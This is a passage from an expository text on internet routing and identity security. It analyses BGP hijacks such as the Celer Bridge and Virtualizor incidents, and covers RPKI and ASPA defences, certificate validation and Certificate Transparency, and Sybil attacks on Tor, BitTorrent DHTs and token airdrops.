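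The thief also had to get past a second check. Many providers build their filters from routing registries, databases in which networks describe the routes they intend to announce. Some of these databases do little to verify their entries. Madory reports in *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* that someone added false entries to one called AltDB, which made it look as though a small British hosting company, QuickHostUK, could carry traffic for Amazon's addresses. It was unclear whether QuickHostUK was also a victim.

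Kacherginsky's *Celer Bridge incident analysis* dates the false entries to 16 August. At 19:39 UTC the next day, QuickHostUK's network announced 44.235.216.0/24 with an Amazon AS as the forged origin. The route was valid under Amazon's ROAs and spread worldwide. The thief also obtained a certificate for Celer's subdomain, so visitors' browsers gave no warning. The site directed their payments to the thief's contracts. Between 19:51 and 21:49, 32 people lost about $235,000, including one who lost $156,000. Amazon began announcing the /24 itself only after 23:00, about an hour after the last false route had disappeared.

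According to Madory, if Amazon had used a strict ROA that authorised only the /11, the thief could have announced the same /11 and competed with Amazon for it, or announced the /24 and had it marked invalid. Arelion, the provider that carried the false route, rejects invalid routes. Madory also notes that a clue was available at the time, because every monitoring point that reported the new Amazon prefix reached it through QuickHostUK, which is strange for a company with so many network connections.

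He adds that ROV is meant to limit accidents, since a determined attacker can always forge the origin. Strict ROAs make the forgery less useful, but they depend on every holder keeping its entries consistent with its routes. The same mistake recurred four years later, when the network vendor Everywan found that a ROA with a maximum length of 24 had validated a forged /24 for all 33 hours of a hijack.

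### Forged papers

A hijacker also needs a provider willing to pass on its announcements. In July 2025 someone got one by deceiving a sales or onboarding department. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes how LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, found unauthorised networks originating part of its own address space. The first sign was a user's complaint that emails had left the server but never arrived.

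LACNIC's staff traced the announcements to an AS number that belonged to a small Indonesian internet provider. They at first suspected the provider, but the culprit was an impostor who had used forged documents and a similar domain name to persuade a multinational carrier that it was connecting the provider's network. The impostor then announced false routes that appeared to originate from other networks and pass through the stolen AS number. The announcements came in three bursts, on 9, 10 and 12 July, lasting about 20, 15 and 5 minutes.

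APNIC interprets the short bursts as reconnaissance to test how far suspicious routes would spread. It describes the result inconsistently, saying in one place that the routes reached a small part of the internet and in another that they propagated widely. It is clear about the causes: the impostor chose origins that would not make the routes invalid, broad maximum lengths helped, and validation was patchy. None of these would have mattered if the carrier had verified its new customer's identity.

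The RPKI had no part in that decision. It can confirm that a prefix's holder has authorised an AS number to originate it, but it doesn't identify the person who emails a carrier and asks for a connection under that number. APNIC recommends that carriers telephone the contact listed in the registry, check how old the applicant's domain is, and refuse letters of authorisation, which are easy to forge. These checks are slow and manual, and skipping them exposes other networks more than the carrier itself.

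### Checking the path

Three further mechanisms examine the path as well as the origin, and they catch different things.

BGPsec adds signatures to the announcement itself. Each network signs the route and the number of the network that will receive it. AS 64511 could not then claim to have received a route from AS 64496, because it would need a signature from AS 64496 that names AS 64511 as the recipient. However, a network that doesn't use BGPsec can't pass the signatures on, so one such network anywhere on the path removes the protection. BGPsec also does not stop leaks. In the MainOne incident, every network really had sent the route to the next, so every signature would have been genuine.

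Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) checks the paths of route announcements against the business relations between networks. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while peers exchange traffic for their own customers, often without payment. Announcements normally go up from customer to provider, cross at most one link between peers, and then go down from provider to customer. A path that goes down and then up usually means that a customer has offered to carry traffic between two of its own providers and would have to pay for that traffic.

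With ASPA, each AS publishes a signed list of its providers in the RPKI. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, set out how a router uses the lists:

1. It removes repeated numbers from the path and starts at the origin.
2. It counts how far the path can climb before a network's list rules out the next network as a provider.
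3. If the route came from the router's own provider, it also starts from the other end and counts how far the path can descend. A route from a customer or peer may only climb.
4. If the permitted stretches are too short to cover the whole path, the path is invalid. If missing lists leave the answer open, the result is "unknown", and the router should treat the route like a valid one.

The forged path "64511, 64496" fails this test when a router receives it from a customer or peer. Each hop in such a path must go from a customer to its provider, but AS 64496's list of providers does not include AS 64511. The path fails even for a forged /16, which a minimal ROA can't stop. The MainOne leak also fails if the content network has published a list, because MainOne is not its provider. APNIC judges that ASPA would have made the LACNIC hijack far harder.

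The hijacker can respond by forging a longer path that includes one of the victim's real providers, but the next step in the path then fails the check against that provider's own list. Each extra network also makes other networks less likely to choose the route. ASPA may miss an attack by a provider on its own customers, because their lists include that provider. Azimov and colleagues consider such an attack unrealistic because the customer could sue or leave. In August 2026 their specification was still a draft.

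The Only-to-Customer attribute is simpler. A network attaches it to a route that it sends to a customer or peer, to mark that the route may now be passed on only to customers. If the recipient's routers support the attribute, they will not send the route to a provider. If a provider receives the route anyway, it can recognise the attribute and reject the route. This would have stopped MainOne's mistake at MainOne, whereas ASPA can't prevent a network from starting a leak. But the attribute isn't signed, so an attacker can delete it.

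| Mechanism | False origin under the hijacker's own number | Forged origin that fits a ROA | Leak of a genuine route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROV | Detects | Misses | Detects only if the prefix is too long |
| BGPsec | Misses | Detects if the whole path uses it | Misses |
| ASPA | Misses | Detects in most positions | Detects most |
| Only-to-Customer | Misses | Misses | Detects accidental ones |

### Attacks that leave origin and path intact

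Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Internet routing security. Stakeholder interests, current and future research directions*, compare defences like these with a wider range of attacks. In an article about the survey, Servillo and colleagues sort the attacks into four classes:

- Route manipulation covers false origins and altered paths.
- Policy violation covers route leaks and the abuse of settings that steer other networks' choice of route.
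- Routing consistency covers attacks on the stability of routing tables, such as constant changes or floods of tiny prefixes.
- Session-based attacks use malformed messages that make routers break off their connections.

The most promising results are for leaks. ASPA could reduce the number of ASes that a leak affects by up to 96% if well-placed networks used it. The Only-to-Customer attribute and a similar marking called Down Only could together suppress more than 98% of leaks that travel over several networks, if selected large carriers adopted both. Both figures are projections, and nobody has yet observed such a drop.

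No cryptographic defence exists for the last two classes or for the abuse of steering settings. On 20 May 2025 an AS in the Asia-Pacific region sent a route with a corrupted attribute, though nobody had falsified its origin or path. Some makes of router discarded the attribute, some passed it on, and Arista's reset their connections. The global routing system carried more than 150,000 updates within ten seconds, and connections failed at Starlink and Disney, among others.

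A network can also flood the routing system with prefixes without making any false announcements. The holder of a single /29 in IPv6, the newer and much larger address system, can split it into 524,288 /48s and is authorised to announce them all. That is more than twice the number of entries in the whole IPv6 routing table, which has about 219,000. Operators cap the number of prefixes they accept from a neighbour, but they set the cap generously to avoid blocking honest growth. Servillo and colleagues admit that they may be overstating the danger, because nearly every incident of these kinds also has an innocent explanation.

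ASPA and BGPsec both check route announcements, but neither can show that a network then forwards packets along the route it announced. A passed check is therefore good evidence about authority and some evidence about the path, but it can't prove that packets are delivered.

### The power of the registries

The RPKI protects address holders from other networks by giving more power to the registries above them. Cooper and colleagues examined what would happen if a registry made a mistake, was compromised by an intruder or obeyed a government that wanted a network offline. Anyone who issues a certificate can revoke it, or overwrite it in the issuer's public directory with one that covers fewer addresses. They compare this power to a landlord's being able to evict a tenant without going to court.

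Revoking a certificate to disable one ROA also disables everything else issued under it, and the other victims would complain. Cooper and colleagues found a more precise method. In one of their examples, the American carrier Sprint has certified addresses for a smaller provider, Continental Broadband, which has signed a ROA for 63.174.16.0/20. Sprint reissues Continental's certificate without the 256 addresses from 63.174.24.0 to 63.174.24.255. The ROA now covers addresses that Continental's certificate lacks, so it becomes invalid, while all of Continental's other ROAs stay valid.

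This is harder to contest across borders. ARIN, the registry for North America, could use its authority over Sprint's certificate to disable ROAs of networks in Europe and the Middle East, whose owners have no vote in ARIN. Registries can also come under government pressure. In 2011, Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to lock the registrations of four address blocks (Shrishak and Shulman, 2020, *Limiting the Power of RPKI Authorities*). RIPE NCC sued the state, but the court dismissed the case. The order covered registration entries, not ROAs, but it shows that a national authority can compel a registry that serves dozens of countries.

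Losing a ROA does not by itself disconnect anyone. The route becomes "not found", and networks accept it as they did before the RPKI existed. In a comment on APNIC's article, the routing engineer Job Snijders defends this as deliberate, because if a registry mistakenly wiped out all its ROAs, a rule against "not found" routes would leave its members unreachable.

This answers the case of a simple deletion, but if a ROA for a larger block still covers the prefix, the route becomes invalid, and networks that enforce ROV drop it. Sprint, for example, could sign a ROA for the whole /12 that contains Continental's addresses. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar risk from neglect, when one of two ROAs for a prefix expires and the other names a different AS. Dropping invalid routes gives the registry its power, but it also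 stops hijackers. If a network protected itself by accepting invalid routes when it had no alternative, it would also accept a hijacker's /24, which never has an alternative of the same length.

Other responses try to constrain the registries. *From the Consent of the Routed*, by Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, proposes tools that detect suspicious changes in the RPKI, and signed statements in which a holder agrees to lose its addresses. Shrishak and Shulman object that an alarm comes after the network has lost business, and that a registry that manages a holder's keys can sign the consent in the holder's name. The RPKI depends heavily on the registries. Müller-Brus and colleagues found that the registries' own servers distributed about 91% of the authorisations in ROAs in December 2025.

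Shrishak and Shulman would divide the signing key among the five registries. Each would have a share, and several would have to cooperate to produce a signature. Routers could check signatures exactly as they do now. An address holder would send its consent to all five registries, and any registry that had not received it would refuse to take part. A Dutch court could still give orders to RIPE NCC, but RIPE NCC could not carry them out alone. The protocol stops if a registry is unavailable, though they think a modified design could tolerate absences. It also leaves providers who run their own signing software exposed to pressure from their own governments. At the end of 2025 the five registries were still separate trust anchors, and each could act alone on the addresses it certified.

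## Certificates obtained through hijacked routes

A network that has diverted traffic meant for the furniture maker Northline still needs a valid certificate for northline.example before it can impersonate the company. But a certificate authority (CA) usually checks applicants over the same routing system, so the hijack may also let the network obtain that certificate.

The certificate check relies on evidence carried over routes that the route filters are supposed to protect, so the two safeguards can fail together. Suppose a false route gets past the filters one time in ten, and an impostor gets past the certificate check one time in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen one time in a hundred. If every false route that gets through also yields a certificate, both happen one time in ten, and the certificate check adds no protection. *Cross-Layer Security*, by Birge-Lee, Wang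 and colleagues, uses the term "cross-layer attacks" for attacks that combine weaknesses at different layers of the network.

### How a CA checks who controls a domain

Before it issues a website certificate, a CA performs domain validation, a test of whether the applicant controls the domain. Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker (2020), in *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security*, describe the procedure for Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues certificates automatically and free of charge. In outline:

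1. The applicant sends the CA a public key and the domain name it wants on the certificate.
2. The CA sends back a random token and tells the applicant where to put it, for example in a file on the domain's website or in a DNS entry.
3. The CA looks up the domain and fetches the token from that place.
4. If the token is there, the CA signs a certificate that ties the domain to the applicant's public key.

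The CA often fetches the token without encryption, because the server may be applying for its first certificate. A hijacker who announces 200.2.16.0/24 can exploit this by requesting a certificate for northline.example. The CA gives the hijacker a token and looks up the name in DNS, which returns Northline's true address, 200.2.16.5. But the CA's request follows the false route to the hijacker's server, which returns the token, and the CA signs a certificate for the hijacker's key. The CA has followed its procedure correctly, but it has treated the delivery of its request to a server as proof of authority over the name.

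The hijacker can also divert traffic meant for the domain's DNS servers and give the CA a false address. Since 15 March 2026, CAs have had to validate DNSSEC. This requirement was on the agenda in *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026), published by the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules. Validation blocks this attack for signed domains, but it can't help when the CA has the genuine address and the hijacker diverts traffic meant for it.

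Researchers at Princeton University tried the attack on real CAs before any thief did. *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018) reports that they obtained bogus certificates from each of the five largest CAs at the time. Nearly three quarters of the domains in the 1.8 million certificates they examined were on prefixes shorter than a /24, so any network could announce a more specific route.

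### MyEtherWallet and KLAYswap

On 24 April 2018, a hijacker targeted users of MyEtherWallet, a website for managing the cryptocurrency Ether, through Amazon's DNS service. Cloudflare (2018), which runs a large public resolver, recorded the American provider eNet announcing false routes for five /24 blocks of Amazon's address space for almost two hours. The blocks contained authoritative DNS servers for Amazon's customers. The hijacker's replacement servers answered only queries about myetherwallet.com, returning addresses at a Russian provider.

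Resolvers that had accepted the false route cached these answers, so a user could reach the fake site even if their own provider had rejected the route. Cloudflare's own resolver picked up the false route in Chicago, Sydney and nine other places. But the hijacker had no valid certificate for the domain, so the fake site presented one the hijacker had signed. Browsers displayed a warning, and the theft worked only on people who clicked past it.

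The web pages of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, loaded code from developers.kakao.com, a server of the technology company Kakao. On 3 February 2022, attackers hijacked that server's addresses and obtained a certificate for its name from the CA ZeroSSL. They could then send KLAYswap's customers an altered version of the code without triggering a browser warning. The altered code redirected the customers' payments. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues point out in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million* that KLAYswap and Kakao were both using encryption properly. KLAYswap counted 407 abnormal transactions from 325 wallets, according to the news site The Record. The Celer Bridge thief used the same method six months later.

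Phill Hallam-Baker, who helped design the web's certificate system at VeriSign, objected in a comment on the Princeton article that KLAYswap was at fault for relying on code that runs in the customer's browser. He wrote that web certificates were only meant to make online shopping as safe as shopping in a store. Birge-Lee replied that KLAYswap could have avoided using Kakao's code, but the attackers could then have hijacked KLAYswap's own domain. Birge-Lee seems right, because the weakness is in how the CA fetches the token and affects any site that uses certificates.

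Another commenter recommended extended validation, in which the CA also makes checks such as phoning the company at its registered number. A phone call would be much harder to divert with a false route. But the attackers could still have applied for an ordinary certificate, which browsers would have accepted.

### Checking from several places

In February 2020, two years before the KLAYswap theft, Let's Encrypt introduced a partial remedy. It began to fetch each token from three remote locations as well as from its own data centre, and it required the data centre fetch and at least two of the remote fetches to succeed.

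Checking from several locations helps when the hijacker announces a prefix of the same length as the victim's. Networks then have two equally specific routes, and many will keep the genuine one. If a hijacker announces Northline's own /20, a request from Frankfurt might go to the hijacker while requests from Oregon and Singapore still reach Northline, whose server doesn't have the token. Let's Encrypt would then refuse to issue the certificate.

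A hijacker could avoid these checks by going to another CA. According to Birge-Lee and colleagues, Let's Encrypt was the only CA that used the checks when the attackers applied to ZeroSSL. They called for a rule that would bind all CAs. The CA/Browser Forum adopted one in *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), with the support of all 22 CAs that voted.

The rule took effect in stages. *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC) Arrives* (2025), a notice from the CA SSL.com, says the extra checks started on 15 March 2025. Since 15 September 2025, CAs have had to refuse a certificate if the remote checks don't confirm the first check. The Swiss CA SwissSign lists further steps that raise the minimum number of locations from two to five by December 2026.

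Checking from more locations helps little against a longer prefix, because no prefix of the same length competes with it and requests from every network that accepts it go to the hijacker. The ballot presents the extra checks as a defence against equally specific hijacks, and routing defences such as the RPKI as the way to limit global ones. The improved check therefore depends on routing defences, and in August 2026 an attacker exploited that dependence.

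### The Virtualizor hijack

Hosting companies use a control panel called Virtualizor to manage virtual servers. Its maker, Softaculous, kept several systems at the German hosting company Hetzner, including the server from which Virtualizor installations download updates. Virtualizor's own disclosure, *Security Incident* (2026), reconstructs the attack from public routing data.

At 20:57 UTC on 28 August 2026, a route to 162.55.80.0/24 appeared in the global routing system. Hetzner had been announcing those 256 addresses only as part of a much larger block, 162.55.0.0/16. The new route's path listed Hetzner's network, AS 24940, as the origin, but Hetzner had not announced the route. The next network in the path after the origin was NexonHost, a small Romanian hosting company, followed by the transit provider that had accepted the route and passed it on.

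Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, thinks the hijacker either broke into NexonHost or was a customer who exploited gaps in its security. He explains that route origin validation did not stop the false route because Hetzner's ROA let AS 24940 originate any prefix from a /16 to a /24 within the block. Routers therefore classed the forgery as valid, as they had in the Celer case.

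The attacker then asked Let's Encrypt for a certificate covering 26 of the company's domain names, including files.virtualizor.com. By then Let's Encrypt was checking from five locations. Because nobody else was announcing a /24, enough of the requests reached the attacker's server for Let's Encrypt to issue the certificate. The certificate appeared in public logs at 21:30, 33 minutes after the hijack began, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026), which uses routing data published by Mingwei Zhang of BGPKIT.

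Softaculous measured the spread of the false route with RIPE's collectors, which receive routes from 368 networks. While a wave of the attack was active, about 72% of these networks typically sent traffic for those addresses towards the attacker. The others had no /24 and used Hetzner's /16. The 72% figure counts networks and is a poor guide to the volume of traffic. All 368 networks carried the false route at some point, but it was unstable. It vanished from nearly all the snapshots for hours at a time during the first night, and the share of networks using it averaged 28% over the whole 33 hours.

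Softaculous reported the hijack to Hetzner and escalated repeatedly. At 08:44 on 29 August, almost twelve hours after the attack began, Hetzner itself announced the /24. Hetzner's path was shorter than the attacker's, and within minutes almost no traffic followed the false route.

Soon after 14:00 that day, Hetzner withdrew its /24. Ipregistry supposes that Hetzner had seen the false route disappear and thought the attack was over. At 19:55 the attacker announced the same false route again and diverted traffic for roughly ten more hours, until Hetzner restored its /24 at 05:45 on 30 August. This time Hetzner kept announcing it for days.

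Virtualizor installations that checked for updates during the hijack received a malicious package that gave the attacker full control of machines running many customers' virtual servers. AlbaHost, a hosting provider, found the package's changes on 5 of its 34 machines. Softaculous believes that only a handful of servers installed the package, but it can't list them because their requests went to the attacker's server and left no trace in its own logs.

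Several safeguards could have interrupted this sequence. Some were missing, and others worked as designed without stopping anything.

| Safeguard | In place on 28 August? | Could it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Transit provider's filter on its customer's routes | Absent or bypassed | Yes, before the route spread |
| Route origin validation | Yes, at many networks | No, because of the loose ROA |
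| Strict ROA for the /16 only | No | Probably, by limiting the spread |
| ASPA | No, Hetzner had published no provider list | Only at networks that check such lists |
| DNSSEC | Makes no difference here | No, the DNS address was genuine |
| Certificate check by the update client | Yes | No, the certificate was valid |
| Domain validation from several places | Yes, from five | Not while the false /24 had no rival |
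| Signed update packages | No | Yes, for the malicious update |

The strict ROA might also have made a second safeguard work. Madory argues that it would have limited the spread of the false /24 so much that Let's Encrypt's locations would have disagreed and the attacker would have got no certificate. That is likely but not certain, since a forged /16 would still have passed as valid and might have diverted traffic from enough of the locations. By 3 September, Hetzner's ROA no longer allowed anything longer than the /16.

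Madory also thinks monitoring could have shortened the attack. As in the Celer case, the clue was that nearly every observation point reached the new prefix through one small hosting company.

### A key the client already holds

Virtualizor's update client accepted the malicious package because it arrived over a valid connection from the right domain name, which was all the client checked. The company admitted in its disclosure that its clients "did not yet cryptographically verify update packages".

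If Softaculous had signed its packages, Virtualizor clients would have refused the attacker's package. The company would have kept a private signing key away from the update server and included the matching public key in every copy of Virtualizor. The client would have used that public key to check the signature on each package it downloaded. The attacker controlled the route and had a certificate for all 26 names, but neither would have provided the private key needed to sign a package. The worst result would have been a day and a half without updates.

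This is end-to-end signing, in which the author signs the content itself and the reader can verify it no matter which servers and networks handled it. It works here because the public key reached the client before the attack. If the client had fetched the key from files.virtualizor.com along with each package, the attacker could have supplied a false key and a matching signature. Someone who installed Virtualizor for the first time during the hijack would have had the same problem, since the program and its key would have arrived together.

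Signing also doesn't protect against an attacker who steals the private key, since they can then sign anything. Even without the key, an attacker can send an old package that has a genuine signature and a known security hole, so a careful client refuses to install an earlier version. On 1 September Softaculous released an update with a tool that looks for signs of the attack, and SecurityWeek's *Malicious Virtualizor Update Served via BGP Hijacking* (2026) reports that the company is adding signatures to all its packages.

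The furniture maker could use the same defence with a carrier it already knows. If its purchasing agent kept Northline's public key from an earlier booking, the agent can check that a new quotation or a change of bank account came from Northline, even if the route has been hijacked. It has no such key for a carrier it is contacting for the first time.

### Finding a false certificate afterwards

An attacker can also get a false certificate by breaking into a CA. In the summer of 2011 an intruder did this to DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them was valid for every subdomain of google.com, and someone used it to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, counted about 300,000 IP addresses that had probably encountered the google.com certificate.

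DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July. It revoked the false certificates it had found, but missed the Google one and did not warn the public. Google could not have known about it either, because browsers accepted a certificate for any domain from any CA they trusted, and CAs did not have to publish the certificates they issued. The false Google certificate was discovered at the end of August only because Google had built a list of the keys it expected for its own sites into its Chrome browser. A user in Iran saw the resulting warning and asked about it on a Google forum. The list was already on the user's machine, as a signing key would have been if Virtualizor had used one. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

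Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for newly issued certificates. It works as follows:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the CA submits the contents to several transparency logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically a day.
3. The CA includes the timestamps in the certificate.
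4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks timestamps from logs it recognises. Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018.
5. Domain owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates in their names.

The structure of the log makes it possible to detect whether an operator has deleted an entry to hide it. The operator hashes every certificate, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it signs and publishes. Changing or deleting any certificate would change that final hash.

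An operator can also prove that a log contains a particular certificate without sending the whole log. The proof needs only the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes for a log with *n* certificates, or about 30 for a billion certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. A dishonest operator might still publish different final hashes to different people, who would notice only if they compared the hashes they received.

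If Chrome had required timestamps from certificate logs in 2011, it would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's certificate for Google unless the certificate had been logged, in which case Google's staff could have seen it.

In the Virtualizor case, the false certificate appeared in the public log more than eleven hours before Hetzner's first countermeasure, and an alert could have led Softaculous to the hijack that same evening. But the attacker could use the certificate as soon as Let's Encrypt issued it. To respond, a domain owner has to monitor the log, distinguish the false entry from routine renewals, and get the CA to revoke the certificate.

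Let's Encrypt eventually revoked this certificate. Revocation protects only software that checks for it, and many programs other than browsers check neither revocation nor log timestamps. A server that had already installed the malicious package remained under the attacker's control until its operator found and removed what the package had added.

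## One party behind many names

A valid certificate shows that someone controls a domain, but the same person may control twenty. Signed DNS records, strict ROAs and transparency logs would all work as intended for each of those domains.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence or escape blame. The name comes from John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, about peer-to-peer systems, where the users' own computers do the work of a central server. These systems rely on redundancy for protection. A user might store a file with five strangers in case one of them deletes it, but if one machine is behind all five names, the user has only one copy. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack a basic threat to open networks of AI agents too.

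### What Douceur proved

Douceur distinguishes an entity, such as a machine or its owner, from an identity, the name others know it by. An identity can be as simple as the hash of a public key. Only the holder of the private key can use that identity, but the same holder can generate a million other identities.

His model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives, the cryptography holds, and attackers can't block anyone's traffic. But it has no trusted authority, so a participant can judge a newcomer only by testing it or by taking the word of others.

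A test can separate two identities only if it demands something that one entity could not do alone. Douceur describes tests of communication capacity, storage and computing power. A tester can accept only replies that arrive within a short interval. It can make each newcomer store a large amount of random data and then ask for excerpts. Or it can pick a random number *y* and require the newcomer to find values *x* and *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* together ends in *n* zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the work of finding a solution, but checking one takes a single hash.

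The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. Douceur's first result is that an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can present ρ identities (rounded down). If an old phone can pass, a server a thousand times as powerful can pass as a thousand phones. A well-designed test can limit the attacker to roughly that number, but not to fewer. The test is therefore useful only if participants have similar resources, which can't be assumed when anyone can rent a server.

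His second result is that one attacker can present any number of identities unless the tester examines all newcomers at the same moment. The attacker solves a puzzle to get the first identity accepted, then uses the same computer for the next. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data and drop any identity that fails. However, the test fills most of a participant's disk, and honest participants would have to keep their disks that full for as long as they stayed.

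Participants could share the work by vouching for newcomers they have tested. Douceur's third result is that if everyone accepts an identity once *q* accepted identities have vouched for it, a group of at least *q* attackers can create unlimited identities. A smaller group can do the same if its combined resources at least equal those of *q* + *n* minimal participants, where *n* is the number of attackers. The *n* is added because each attacker may have some resources left over that are not enough to support another identity. For example, if *q* = 5 and the minimal participant is a phone, one attacker as powerful as six phones can pass enough tests to get five invented identities accepted. Those five can then vouch for any others it invents.

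The fourth result shows that even an attacker with only a phone can get many false names accepted if the honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* = 5, the attacker divides them into 200 groups of five and presents a different name to each group in turn, using its whole capacity each time. Five honest participants vouch for each name, so a participant who relies on vouching accepts all 200. A system designed to survive with a third of its identities false would then fail if one entity in 600 were an attacker.

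To prevent this, all the honest participants would have to run their tests at the same time, and an honest newcomer would have to answer all of them. Douceur shows that the newcomer could combine many puzzles into one and solve that. It probably couldn't combine storage tests this way, since space that holds one tester's data can't hold another's.

From these results he concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources, they all test each other at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of attackers in the whole system. The four proofs take a few lines each and are hard to fault. Twenty identical machines in one room might meet the conditions, but he claims that no large system can, which is a practical judgement, though a convincing one.

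Douceur also warns that a system may depend on an authority without its designers noticing. Some peer-to-peer systems derived identities from internet addresses, so the bodies that allocate addresses were in effect their identity authority. This arrangement gives weaker protection when addresses are plentiful, as in IPv6.

### Relays in the Tor network

Tor hides its users' internet addresses by sending their traffic through a chain of volunteer-run servers called relays. The operator of the first relay, or guard, can see the user's address, and the operator of the last can see the destination. Someone who runs both can link the address to the destination by matching the timing of the traffic, so Tor's protection depends on the two relays having different operators.

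On 30 January 2014 a group of fast relays joined the network. *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014), published by the Tor Project, puts the group at about 115 relays with 6.4% of the network's guard capacity. Clients at the time used three guards each. If a client chose them in proportion to capacity, the chance that at least one belonged to the group was about

1 − (1 − 0.064)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 18%

and it rose over the following months as clients replaced their guards.

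The attackers targeted users of hidden services, websites reachable only through Tor. To find such a site, a client looks it up on a relay that serves as a directory. When the directory was one of the attackers' relays, it encoded the site's name as a pattern of two message types and sent it back towards the client. If the attackers also ran the client's guard, they read the pattern there and learned which address had looked up which site.

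The Tor Project found the group on 4 July and removed it. A monitoring script had reported the relays when they joined, all in two address blocks, but staff had decided they were too small a part of the network to worry about. Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network*, count 121 relays after the January batch and 123 blocked addresses in July, and suppose that the operators were researchers linked to Carnegie Mellon University. Readers of the advisory estimated that renting the servers cost between $3,000 and $17,000.

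A much larger group of 4,615 relays appeared in Google's cloud that December but achieved much less. The relays would have made up almost half of all hidden-service directories if they had qualified for the role. New relays have to run for some time before they qualify, and Tor's directory authorities, the servers that publish the list of relays, began to reject the group after ten hours.

The operator known as KAX17 was more patient. According to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*, it had been active since at least 2017 and at its peak ran more than 900 of Tor's 9,000 to 10,000 relays. At one point a user had a 16% chance of entering Tor through a KAX17 relay, a 35% chance of using one in the middle and up to a 5% chance of leaving through one. About a tenth of the relays could handle a third of the middle traffic because Tor sends more traffic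 to faster relays.

KAX17 spread its relays over more than 50 ASes and usually left out contact details. Someone using an email address from its early relays had argued on a Tor mailing list against removing such relays. The Tor Project removed the group's exit relays in October 2020 and, after an anonymous tip, several hundred other relays in November 2021. *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* (gk, 2022) blames the delay on poor monitoring tools, a lack of trust between staff and volunteers, and too few resources. The Tor Project still did not know who had run the relays or why.

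These cases probably understate the problem, because investigators find groups that make mistakes. Winter and colleagues looked for relays that had similar settings or went online and offline together. Their methods missed a group that redirected visitors from Bitcoin sites to impostor pages. Its relays had joined gradually and had little in common, and the researchers connected them only because they all carried out the same attack.

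### Hundreds of thousands of names on a few machines

BitTorrent users can find each other through the Mainline DHT (distributed hash table), a lookup table spread across their own computers. Each computer chooses its own 160-bit ID and stores contact details for users sharing files whose identifiers are close to that ID. IDs are free, and nobody checks who takes them.

Wang and Kangasharju, in *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT*, estimated that the network contained about 300,000 false nodes by late 2011. One operator, whom they nicknamed Mr. 50 after the start of his internet address, ran between 80,000 and 290,000 of them from a few machines at Amazon. Whenever a computer searched for an ID, he claimed to hold it. When another computer later checked whether he was still online, he answered with a random ID. The protocol did not require computers to check for a mismatch,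 so he didn't have to remember which IDs he had used.

The researchers caught Mr. 50 by searching for IDs that almost certainly did not exist. An honest node would have replied with its nearest neighbours, but he claimed to own every ID they searched for.

A large internet provider also ran false nodes, each with an ID one higher than a file's identifier. It seems to have wanted its customers to download from each other, which would save it money on outside traffic. For some popular files, more than 90% of the peers it suggested to a client on its network were on the same network. Wang and Kangasharju saw no malice from either operator, though both could have monitored users or disrupted downloads.

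A privacy tool called Vanish stored pieces of encryption keys on Vuze, another BitTorrent lookup network, and relied on the network to delete them after some hours so that old messages would become unreadable. In an experiment, researchers showed that a malicious operator could defeat this protection by joining under many identities. They copied the pieces before deletion and recovered the keys to more than 99% of messages.

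Wang and Kangasharju proposed that a node should include a small challenge in its request and check the ID in each reply. An attacker would then need memory and computing power to keep track of every false name, but could still choose the IDs. *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (2025) describes the same weakness in a newer file-storage network, where an attacker can place many false nodes around one piece of content and deny access to it.

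### Farmed accounts in token giveaways

Blockchain projects often reward early users with free tokens, a practice called an airdrop. They usually decide who qualifies by looking at the activity of each wallet address. Since anyone can create addresses for almost nothing, one person can qualify many times.

The Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, required users to make at least two transfers, worth $1,000 or more in total, to qualify for its airdrop. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines 150 groups of addresses, 3,551 addresses in all, that users had reported and Hop had confirmed as farmed. In 83 groups, a single address had funded more than 80% of the others. In about half the groups, most of the addresses had taken part in chains of transfers in which nearly the same sum moved on within 30 minutes.

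These chains are an example of Douceur's second result. The same $1,000 could qualify one address after another under Hop's rule, so an attacker didn't need a separate $1,000 for each identity. Luo and colleagues estimate that many groups would have made a profit if Hop had not disqualified them, while others would have lost money on fees.

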